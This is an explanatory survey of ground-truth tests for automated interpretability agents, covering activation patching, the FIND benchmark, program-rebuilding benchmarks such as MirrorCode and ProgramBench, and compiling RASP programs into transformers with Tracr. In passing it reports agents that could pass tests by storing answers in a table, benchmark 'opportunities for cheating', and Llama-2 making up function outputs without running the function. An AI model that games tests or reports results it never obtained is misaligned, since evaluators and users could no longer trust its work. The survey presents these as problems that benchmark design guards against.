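# Compiled transformers and synthetic functions as ground truth for automated interpretability agents

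## Why interpretability agents need networks with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what procedure the network follows. People have mostly done this slowly, by hand, one behaviour at a time. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments on a network or function, then explains how it works. Testing such an agent requires comparing its explanations with correct ones, which nobody has for most networks. Researchers therefore also test agents on networks and functions with a ground truth, meaning a correct account of the mechanism, known because someone built the mechanism to match it.

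### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A later layer can use what an earlier one added, unless a layer in between has removed it.

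Each component that adds to the stream is either an attention head or an MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give to the current position and to each earlier one, and copies over some of what the stream holds there. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network of an older, simpler kind that transforms the information at one position at a time. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token the model could produce next.

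A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Localisation means finding which components belong to the circuit, and explanation means saying what each one does and what they compute together. In the GPT-2 circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) points out that software now does much of the localisation, while explanation still depends largely on people.

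In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up others that are active on the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

How much an agent can find out depends on its access. An agent with black-box access can only choose inputs and observe outputs. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) gave its agents only this kind of access. White-box access lets an agent inspect weights and activations (the values the network computes on a particular input). An agent needs white-box access to distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output on every input.

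### Ablation and activation patching

Some white-box tools read a network's activations without changing them. The logit lens, for example, applies the network's final step to an intermediate layer to show which token the network would pick if it stopped there. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such observation with intervention, which changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. A network can carry information it never uses, so finding information in an activation doesn't show that it affects the output.

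The simplest intervention is ablation, which overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". They note that the activations on this prompt hold several facts together: the sentence is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the statement is about a location. Zeroing a component destroys whichever of these facts it held, so we cannot tell from a wrong answer which one mattered.

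Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input. In their example it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of every component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the normal run.
4. Repeat for the other components.

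If the patch pushes the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Language and sentence form are the same in both prompts, so they cannot be the cause. The partner prompt determines what the patch tests, so patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents language.

Patching results can be misleading when components are redundant. If two heads can each produce "Rome" on their own, overwriting only one changes nothing, which can wrongly suggest that neither matters. Patching in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, would expose both, because it tests whether a component is sufficient for an answer rather than necessary. Real models contain such redundancy. When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, previously idle backup heads partly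 compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head was still detectable but looked much less important than it is.

Even a clean positive result establishes only that a component matters, not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of a component's role. To distinguish between these accounts, a researcher has to work out where they predict different results and run that experiment. Agents are supposed to take on this part of the job.

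### What an agent does, and why its report is hard to grade

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a typical one on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model from Anthropic. They gave it circuits that human researchers had already localised, with twenty example prompts for each task, and asked for the role of each component. The agent's work on one component runs in a loop:

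- Observe. The agent looks at attention patterns and logit-lens readings for some of the prompts.
- Hypothesise. It writes down three to five roles that would account for what it has seen.
- Intervene. It picks the next experiments, gives its reasons, and often writes new prompts for them. To see whether a head in the Mary-and-John circuit responds only to acts of giving, it tried a sentence in which one person "talked to" another.
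- Report. When it has settled on an answer, it stops calling tools and returns a short description with the main evidence.

Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to analyze. Khan and colleagues' agent follows much the same loop but adds a useful step before each test, writing down which result would refute its hypothesis. It records refuted hypotheses in the notes for the next round.

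The agent's report usually reads well, which makes its errors harder to notice. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithful explanations are hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. A network trained by ordinary gradient descent, with no circuit imposed, has no known correct explanation to check the report against. The obvious substitute is a published analysis by human experts.

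Haklay and colleagues tried that with six published circuit analyses and found problems with the keys. One analysis had labelled a head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not support this label. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader who trusted the key would have marked the agent down for a reasonable doubt. Agreement with the key can also mislead, because an agent may already know the answer. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles from memory, and for another task it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

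Even with better human analyses, an explanation could pass the field's usual tests while rival explanations pass them just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network trained to compute XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to enumerate the possible circuits. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single sub-network could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. The paper also tested two different algorithms for XOR and found that both matched the network perfectly under interventions. This is a toy network, but a larger one would have more candidate circuits.

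Researchers can instead choose a mechanism first and build a network that implements it. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. Other researchers train a network under constraints that make it follow a chosen circuit, or write the weights directly. The builder then knows what each part is for and can check an explanation without relying on an expert's judgement. The tasks can also be obscure, so the agent benefits less from what it remembers. Khan and colleagues assembled 84 such circuits for their benchmark and deliberately left out the two versions of the Mary-and-John task.

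### A precedent from neuroscience

The idea of testing methods on a machine people already understand predates interpretability agents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. A simulation let them observe all 3,510 transistors and every wire, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

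In one experiment, essentially an ablation, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that one game needs at start-up and another does not, but a brain study might interpret the same result as evidence of a transistor specialised for Donkey Kong. Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors showed strong "tuning" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the examples shown is directly connected with it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed another.

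Jonas and Kording could tell the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. They concluded that the methods fell well short of an understanding of the processor, however much data they had, and called for testing such methods on systems with known ground truth. They added that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Activation patching with closely matched prompts is an attempt at that kind of control.

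The chip is deterministic, has one type of transistor and is open to any manipulation, so there is little reason to expect a method that fails on it to work on a brain. Success on the chip would be weaker evidence about how a method would perform on a brain, because the chip is easier to study.

### Ways of scoring an explanation

An evaluator who knows the correct answer still has to decide how to compare an agent's explanation with it. The four common methods all accept some wrong explanations.

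Matching labels is the scoring method that takes the least effort. Khan and colleagues sort components into five roles (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper and combiner) and count how often the agent picks the right one. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same number. But the labels are coarse, and 72 of the 163 components in their benchmark are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. An agent can also choose the right label and still describe the component wrongly. When a small Qwen model was the agent, 67% of its labels were correct, but its written descriptions of the same components scored only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

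A language model usually judges those written descriptions by comparing the agent's explanation with the correct one. The judge can recognise paraphrases and give partial credit, but it may also favour text that it wrote itself, so Khan and colleagues used two judges and kept the lower score. The resulting scores agreed substantially with human ratings. Scores also depend on the question the judge is given. Haklay and colleagues had their judge pick whichever published description was closest to the agent's. For one of their circuits, the published analysis had only two groups of components, so a vague explanation had a fair chance of being matched to the right one.

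Running the explanation as code removes the need for a judge. Schwettmann and colleagues asked agents to write a program that imitates a hidden function, then compared the program's outputs with the function's. For functions on text, the outputs had to match on all ten test inputs. Ten inputs can miss a rare exception, and a more serious problem for circuits is that the test doesn't check how the outputs are computed. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a program for either would pass on a network that uses the other. A stricter test puts the code back into the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which researchers replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image network with handmade ones.

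Predicting interventions comes closest to testing the mechanism itself. The evaluator asks what the explanation implies for a given ablation or patch, then performs it. The weakness is in the choice of interventions, which mostly change one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can hide. Let component A feed component B, and summarise their outputs by two numbers, *a* and *b*. In the simplest case, patching A makes B recompute along a straight line, *b* = *ma* + *c*. Patching B leaves *a* at its normal value, *a*₀. Every single-component experiment therefore lands on one of two lines. Now take any explanation that predicts the output from *a* and *b*, and add to it a multiple of

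(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*).

This term is zero on both lines, so the altered explanation fits every single patch exactly as well as the original did, but it predicts different results when both components change together. If the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree up to three, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of candidate explanations untested with two components, and 71.4% with five.

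How much this matters in practice is less clear. In 185 runs on trained language models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches were always somewhat sensitive to such a difference, but much less so than joint ones. When they ran the missing experiments on one connection in the Mary-and-John circuit, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They treat that result as exploratory. The practical lesson is to include some joint interventions in the test. This is easy on a built network because the correct prediction follows from the design.

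All of these methods score agents on mechanisms that someone designed to be explicable. Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on toy models can reward methods that don't carry over to realistic ones. A trained network's mechanism is not planned by anyone, so it need not resemble a short program, and its features may share neurons through superposition. It is still unclear how well an agent's success on designed mechanisms predicts its success on learned ones.

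## Tests on hidden functions that an agent can only query

In the simplest test with a known answer, the agent queries a hidden function through a command. It submits an input, gets an output, and repeats this until it is ready to describe the function. FIND, the benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, works this way. It tests whether an agent can choose revealing inputs. This skill also matters for white-box work, because an agent that cannot choose such inputs for a one-line function will probably not choose good ones for an attention head.

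### The functions in FIND

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) contains 2,275 functions, of which 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of letters, and 275 take words or names.

The numeric functions have familiar shapes, such as straight lines, sine waves, steps and absolute values, with randomly drawn parameters. An agent could recognise many of these from a handful of points, so the researchers added four complications, each to about 15% of the functions:

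- Composition. The function is the sum or product of two simpler ones.
- Noise. Every output has a random amount added to it.
- Corruption. Random values close to the function's average replace the real outputs on part of the range, either inside or outside some interval. The agent has to report where the interval starts and ends.
- Approximation. A small neural network, trained on 10,000 points from the original function, takes its place.

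Thirty percent of the string functions apply a single operation, such as reversing the string or replacing one letter with another. The rest chain operations. For example, one moves the last letter forward by one place in the alphabet and then reverses the string, which turns "apple" into "flppa".

For the 275 word functions, a language model plays the part of a neuron or a larger module. The model is Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and it follows a rule that the agent cannot see. In 200 of these functions, the rule concerns a concept. For "road transport", Vicuna has to answer 1 if a word is related to road transport and 0 if it isn't. The function returns

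*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. Sixty of the 200 respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of real neurons that respond to several things. The other 75 word functions apply a factual relation, such as country to capital, and most of them have an exception: they return "undefined" for countries in South America, for example.

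The ground truth for the word functions is less exact than a formula. People listed ten related words for each concept, and Vicuna's average output was 0.85 on those words and 0.08 on words from other concepts, but it averaged only 0.38 on the words for "hiking". On the factual relations, it was right 91.2% of the time. An agent could therefore correctly describe what one of these functions does and still disagree with the official answer.

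### How FIND scores an answer

For numeric and string functions the agent writes Python code as well as a description. If *f* is the true numeric function and *g* is the agent's version, the normalised squared error is

E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²],

where E means the average over inputs from −128 to 128. Anything under 0.1 counts as a success. Code for a string function has to reproduce the output exactly on ten test strings.

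The researchers score descriptions in words with what they call a unit test. A judge model is given the agent's description and three input-output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the pair that best fits the description. It does this ten times per function. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so a score of 0.33 means the description didn't help the judge. A score of 0.56 is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect.

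The judge was a copy of Vicuna that the researchers had trained for this job. When they gave it correct descriptions, it picked the right pair at least 95% of the time in every category. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions of word functions had rank correlations of about 0.9 with human raters' scores. The researchers had also tried asking GPT-4 whether two descriptions matched, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

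The unit test can also miss errors in a description. For example, "reverses the string" is a wrong description of the function that turns "apple" into "flppa", but it would still lead the judge to the right pair if the other two pairs showed a capitalised word and a word with one letter replaced.

### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 did best. For the word functions, the researchers also gave GPT-4 ten example inputs, either in place of its own experiments or as a starting point for them.

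| Functions | Scoring method | Own experiments | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code, error under 0.1 | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| String | Code, ten exact matches | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| String | Unit test | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept | Unit test | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relation | Unit test | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

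Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on the scoring method. On the same string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its descriptions.

These scores are too old to predict much about how a current agent would do. GPT-4's mistakes are more instructive than Llama-2's. Llama-2 often made up the function's outputs without running it, a problem that hardly needs planning for today.

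One weakness was GPT-4's poor search. On the concept functions, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it started from ten example words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. It also scored 0.89 from the examples alone, without running any experiments. So GPT-4 could usually name a concept once it had seen words that triggered the function, but it had trouble finding such words. Without examples, it tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or the *New York Times*. Part of the gain came from a hint, though, because the people who listed the example words knew the concept. On relations, experiments raised the score from 0.74 with examples alone to 0.92.

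In a published run on the road-transport function, GPT-4 happened to include "car" among its first six words, and the word scored 0.98. The agent then tried other vehicles and concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". This is close, but "train" had scored only 0.13, which should have counted against "ground". The agent tried 25 words but none like "highway" or "traffic", so the run couldn't show whether the function responds only to vehicles or to anything connected with roads.

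GPT-4's run on one numeric function went further wrong. The hidden function was

*f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2.

This is a smooth step down. The output is 9.7 for very negative inputs and 0.7 for large positive ones, and nearly all of the drop happens between 3 and 9. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. The first two gave 9.7, zero gave 9.69995, and the last two gave 0.7.
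2. It tried six more points and found 9.7 at −50 and below, and 0.7 at 50 and above. It correctly inferred that the change happens somewhere in between.
3. It tried every whole number from −50 to 50. The results included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7.
4. It reported that the function is 9.7 up to −6, falls between −6 and 0 "with some noise", and is 0.7 above 0.

The agent had collected all the data it needed but put the drop in the wrong place. Its code returns 0.7 at zero, although its first experiment had given 9.69995 there and the function has no noise.

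The agent's code is clearly wrong only between −6 and about 8, which is about 5% of the range. FIND's formula gives a normalised error of about 0.04 between the two functions, well under the limit of 0.1, so this answer would pass. Averaging the error over a wide range is a poor way to check whether an agent has understood a function whose interesting behaviour occurs in a small part of that range.

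The relations with exceptions had a similar problem. GPT-4 almost never discovered the exception, and described "country to capital, except in South America" in much the same way as plain "country to capital". Yet it scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to a lenient unit test, in which only two of the ten rounds used the exceptional inputs. They point out that in a real network such an exception could come from a bias in the training data, which an investigator would want to find.

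For numeric functions, though not for words, an agent could search on a regular grid, which would help a lot. The shortest corrupted intervals are 5 units long, so testing a point every 5 units would take about 52 queries and be sure to land in one.

### Synthetic neurons for a vision agent

An agent for images can get its first examples from a large collection of pictures. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that describes features in vision networks and comes from the same MIT laboratory as FIND. MAIA treats a neuron much as FIND treats a function, with an image as the input and the strength of the neuron's response as the output.

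*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts. According to the instructions for that version, the agent can retrieve the real images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images, and measure the neuron's response to any of them. The retrieved images provide the kind of starting examples that GPT-4 needed on FIND. Editing allows controlled comparisons, so if a neuron responds to a photograph of a dog on a beach, the agent can remove the dog and see whether the response disappears. The agent has to give its answer after 25 rounds.

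MAIA's developers made a set of synthetic vision neurons with known correct descriptions, then tested MAIA on these and on neurons from several trained vision models. In both cases, its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. The result for synthetic neurons is easier to interpret, because on the trained neurons MAIA could match the experts by making the same mistakes.

Even a perfect label describes only which images make a neuron respond, not how the earlier layers detect what is in them.

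### Rebuilding whole programs

By 2026, researchers were giving agents much larger hidden functions. In two benchmarks, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters and bioinformatics tools. The agent can run the original program with any arguments and gets the documentation and some of the test cases, but it has no source code or internet access. Scoring is far stricter than FIND's, because a solution has to reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, and there are often thousands of tests. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of them hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers in a table.

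One of the targets is gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, Opus 4.7 led overall with 56% when the benchmark came out in June 2026, though every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as estimating that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

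*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks of the same kind, with programs ranging from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code, and the median task has 770 hidden tests. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within days, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task (Lieret, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, 2026).

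Partial scores on ProgramBench call for some caution. After auditing the benchmark, Vetto built a rival set of 50 tasks, *ProgramBench Vetted*, with added controls against duplicated tests, unfair tests and opportunities for cheating. Vetto has its own product to promote, but duplicated tests would distort a score that counts the share of tests passed.

Finding the right inputs still matters in these larger tasks. The four models whose actions Yang and colleagues analysed in detail spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams in which a lead agent could hand work to helpers that explored the program and planned, wrote code, checked the result, or did all three. Teams that used helpers only for exploration and planning matched the score of teams that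 used them throughout, at half the cost. Each extra $100 spent this way raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with at most 2.4 for the other arrangements. Cheaper models were also useful as explorers, but lowered the score when they wrote the code. Help with exploration seems to have the advantage because the agents must discover what the program does. On Commit0, a benchmark where the agents start with an outline of the code, help with writing code was worth more.

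This is a large advance on GPT-4's struggle to locate a single step in a curve, but the tasks differ in ways that favour the newer agents. FIND gives an agent little beyond the type of input and a warning that there may be exceptions, so the agent has to discover an exception like the South American countries without documentation. A command-line program comes with documentation that lists its commands and options, so the agent knows where to look. Yang and colleagues checked their tests and found none that used an option missing from the documentation.

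Memorisation may also help, since the target programs are public and models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had memorised. It concludes that memorisation isn't the main factor in the results but may contribute. Yang and colleagues made models use a different programming language from the original, which should make copying from memory harder. The scores of two Claude models fell noticeably, while those of three GPT models rose by 4.2%.

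### Why behaviour does not settle the mechanism

A program that passes every test may still differ from the original on untested inputs. In a sample of 100 ProgramBench programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines. More testing can reveal more differences in output, but it cannot distinguish mechanisms that agree on every input, such as the two ways of computing XOR.

Two small networks that compute the absolute value, |*x*|, illustrate what an agent misses as a result. Both contain a unit that outputs max(*x*, 0), which is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise.

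- Network A computes max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0).
- Network B computes 2 max(*x*, 0) − *x*.

Networks A and B both return 3 for inputs of 3 and −3, and they give the same output for every other number. An agent can't tell them apart by querying them, but it can with one ablation. If the agent sets the unit they share to zero and enters 3, network A returns 0 and network B returns −3. "Computes the absolute value" is a correct description of both networks, but an agent couldn't predict either result from it.

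FIND has the same ambiguity. About 15% of its numeric functions are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula, and an agent gets full credit for reporting the formula. The road-transport function is Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters, following a written instruction, and the correct answer is "responds to words about road transport". In both cases the ground truth correctly describes the behaviour, but the underlying mechanism is as obscure as that of any other trained network.

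The rebuilt programs show that mechanisms can differ greatly even when behaviour is similar. Yang and colleagues compared the models' code with the originals, using only solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The models' solutions had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Across all runs, the models used the original's programming language only half the time. Some of the solutions may be shorter because they lack features, since many were incomplete. That explanation doesn't apply to the first task that GPT-5.5 solved in full, which it did at two reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python. The two programs may share an algorithm, but passing the tests doesn't show that they do, or that either works like the original.

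Software engineers welcome the freedom to implement a function differently, because a replacement program only has to do the same job. Yang and colleagues contrast their task with decompilation, which tries to recover the original code from the finished program. Mechanistic interpretability is closer to decompilation, because a different procedure is a wrong answer even if it produces the same outputs.

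Black-box skill is still useful for that work. Schwettmann and colleagues defend FIND on the grounds that almost every automated interpretability method describes some part of a network from the outside. If an agent could do this for each component of a circuit, and knew how the components connect, it could explain how the circuit works. But a component in the middle of a network receives whatever the earlier layers produce, so an agent that can only choose prompts has limited control over the component's input. Schwettmann and colleagues called the abilities that FIND tests "necessary, but not sufficient", and hoped to add white-box problems later, including parts of the Mary-and-John circuit. The 84 circuits that Khan and colleagues assembled are a white-box test.

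## Compiling a RASP program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, calculates a transformer's weights from a program written in a small language called RASP. The program then serves as the ground truth for a white-box test.

### The RASP language

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which is designed around what a transformer can do. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per input position. The built-in variables are *tokens*, which is the input itself, and *indices*, which numbers the positions from zero. Programmers build all other variables from these two with four operations.

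| Operation | Effect | Example on "hello" | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | Computes a value at each position from other values at that position | *indices* + 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | MLP layer |
| Select | Sets which positions each position takes information from | Selecting equal tokens links each "l" to both "l"s and every other letter to itself | Attention pattern of a head |
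| Aggregate | Averages a variable over the selected positions | Marking each "l" with 1 and averaging over the whole word gives 0.4 everywhere | What the head writes to the stream |
| Selector width | Counts the selected positions | Counting equal tokens gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | Attention head, then MLP layer |

A select and an aggregate together make one attention head. Aggregation is the only way to move information between positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

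These restrictions let a programmer work out from the code how many layers and heads a task needs. Weiss and colleagues did this for eight tasks, such as reversing and sorting, and trained transformers of the predicted sizes. The best transformer for each task got at least 95.99% of its outputs right, and most got more than 99.5%. But the weights came from ordinary training, because calculating them from the program was beyond the paper's scope.

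Khan and colleagues based their five role labels on these operations. For example, an MLP layer that tests a token for a property is an indicator, and one that merges two earlier variables is a combiner. A head that copies a value from a position chosen by its index is a router.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated the calculation of the weights. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

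```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input (c, x, a), the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

Tracr turns this into weights as follows:

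1. **Trace the program.** Tracr draws a graph of which operation depends on which. Here *is_x* depends on *tokens*, and *frac_prevs* depends on *is_x* and, through the selection, on *indices*.
2. **Infer the possible values.** The user specifies the vocabulary and the maximum input length, so Tracr can work forward through the graph and list the values that each variable might take. The list sometimes includes values that never occur, but it leaves out none that do.
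3. **Give each variable its own subspace.** By default a variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. Averages need a different encoding, in which a single dimension holds the number itself, so the programmer marks *is_x* and *frac_prevs* as numerical. No two variables share a dimension anywhere in the network.
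4. **Build the components.** Each elementwise operation becomes an MLP. If its input is a token or another category, the MLP works as a lookup table. If input and output are numbers, the MLP sorts the input into narrow bins and returns a stored output for each. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
5. **Assign the components to layers.** Tracr finds the longest chain of operations leading to each component and uses it to choose a layer. It also puts components that can run in parallel into the same layer.
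6. **Assemble the weight matrices.** Tracr merges the components in each layer and adjusts the matrices to fit a standard transformer.

The example needs an MLP layer followed by an attention head. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, always starting with attention, so the compiled model has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing. Lindner and colleagues' version has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the token, its position, and a constant 1), and the other two hold *is_x* and *frac_prevs*.

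### The running fraction of "x", position by position

Tracr puts a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of every input. RASP allows a position to select nothing, but an attention head cannot, because its weights always add up to 1. When the program selects no other position, the head attends to BOS. According to DeepMind's Tracr documentation, without BOS a head with nothing selected would attend equally to every position.

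On the input (BOS, c, x, a), the first attention layer adds nothing. The first MLP looks up each token and writes 1 to the *is_x* dimension if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. The head in the second attention layer then averages those numbers.

| Position | First MLP writes to *is_x* | Positions the head averages | Head writes to *frac_prevs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | c | 0 |
| x | 1 | c, x | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 |
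| a | 0 | c, x, a | (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 |

The last MLP adds nothing, and the final step of the network reads the answer from the *frac_prevs* dimension.

The head computes its averages with ordinary attention. At the position of "x", it gives a score of 1 to each selected position ("c" and "x"), 0 to the unselected one ("a") and 1/2 to BOS. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100. The head then applies softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum. The weights on "c" and "x" are almost exactly 1/2 each, while BOS gets about 10⁻²² and "a" gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The program has to exclude "a" explicitly because, by default, heads in Tracr's models can attend to later positions, unlike those in GPT-2.

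To compute selector width, the attention head attends to BOS as strongly as to the selected positions, and averages a variable that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else. If the program selects *w* positions, the average is 1/(1 + *w*), and the next MLP recovers *w* from it. For an "l" in "hello", the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns this into 2.

An evaluator can also use the program to predict the result of an intervention. Suppose an agent runs the network on (c, x, a) but patches in the first MLP's output from a run on (x, x, a). The *is_x* values become 1, 1 and 0, so the outputs should be 1, 1 and 2/3. An agent that thought the head read the tokens directly would predict no change from 0, 1/2 and 1/3, because the first token is still "c". The evaluator can distinguish this explanation from the correct one without a judge.

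### What the compiler guarantees

In a compiled transformer, the builder knows which component writes each variable and which dimensions hold it. In the running example, only the first MLP writes *is_x* and only one head writes *frac_prevs*. This holds for every input within the chosen vocabulary and length.

The answer key can still differ from the source program. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a variable in the source code may not exist in the network. One component can also perform several operations. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that subtracts the running fraction of closing brackets from that of opening brackets. The resulting network has no more layers than the one for "x", because the first MLP marks both kinds of bracket and the next attention layer computes both fractions. The last MLP then does the subtraction. An agent that described the first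 MLP as a detector of opening brackets would miss that it also marks closing brackets.

Because the programmer chooses the algorithm, researchers can build networks that behave alike but work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected result, and two use counting to look for duplicates. They made 100 networks from each program, varying the architecture and weights but keeping the algorithm. They then tested a measure that uses the similarity of two networks' activations to judge whether they share a mechanism. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.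 Without knowing the algorithms, they couldn't have told whether a low score was correct. An agent limited to black-box access would have almost no evidence for telling the algorithms apart, since all the networks were at least 96% accurate on the same task.

### What Tracr cannot express or does inefficiently

A RASP program gives one definite output at each position, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Components in real circuits often make some tokens more or less likely, as the name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit do, and RASP cannot express this. It also has no graded attention, because each position is either selected or not.

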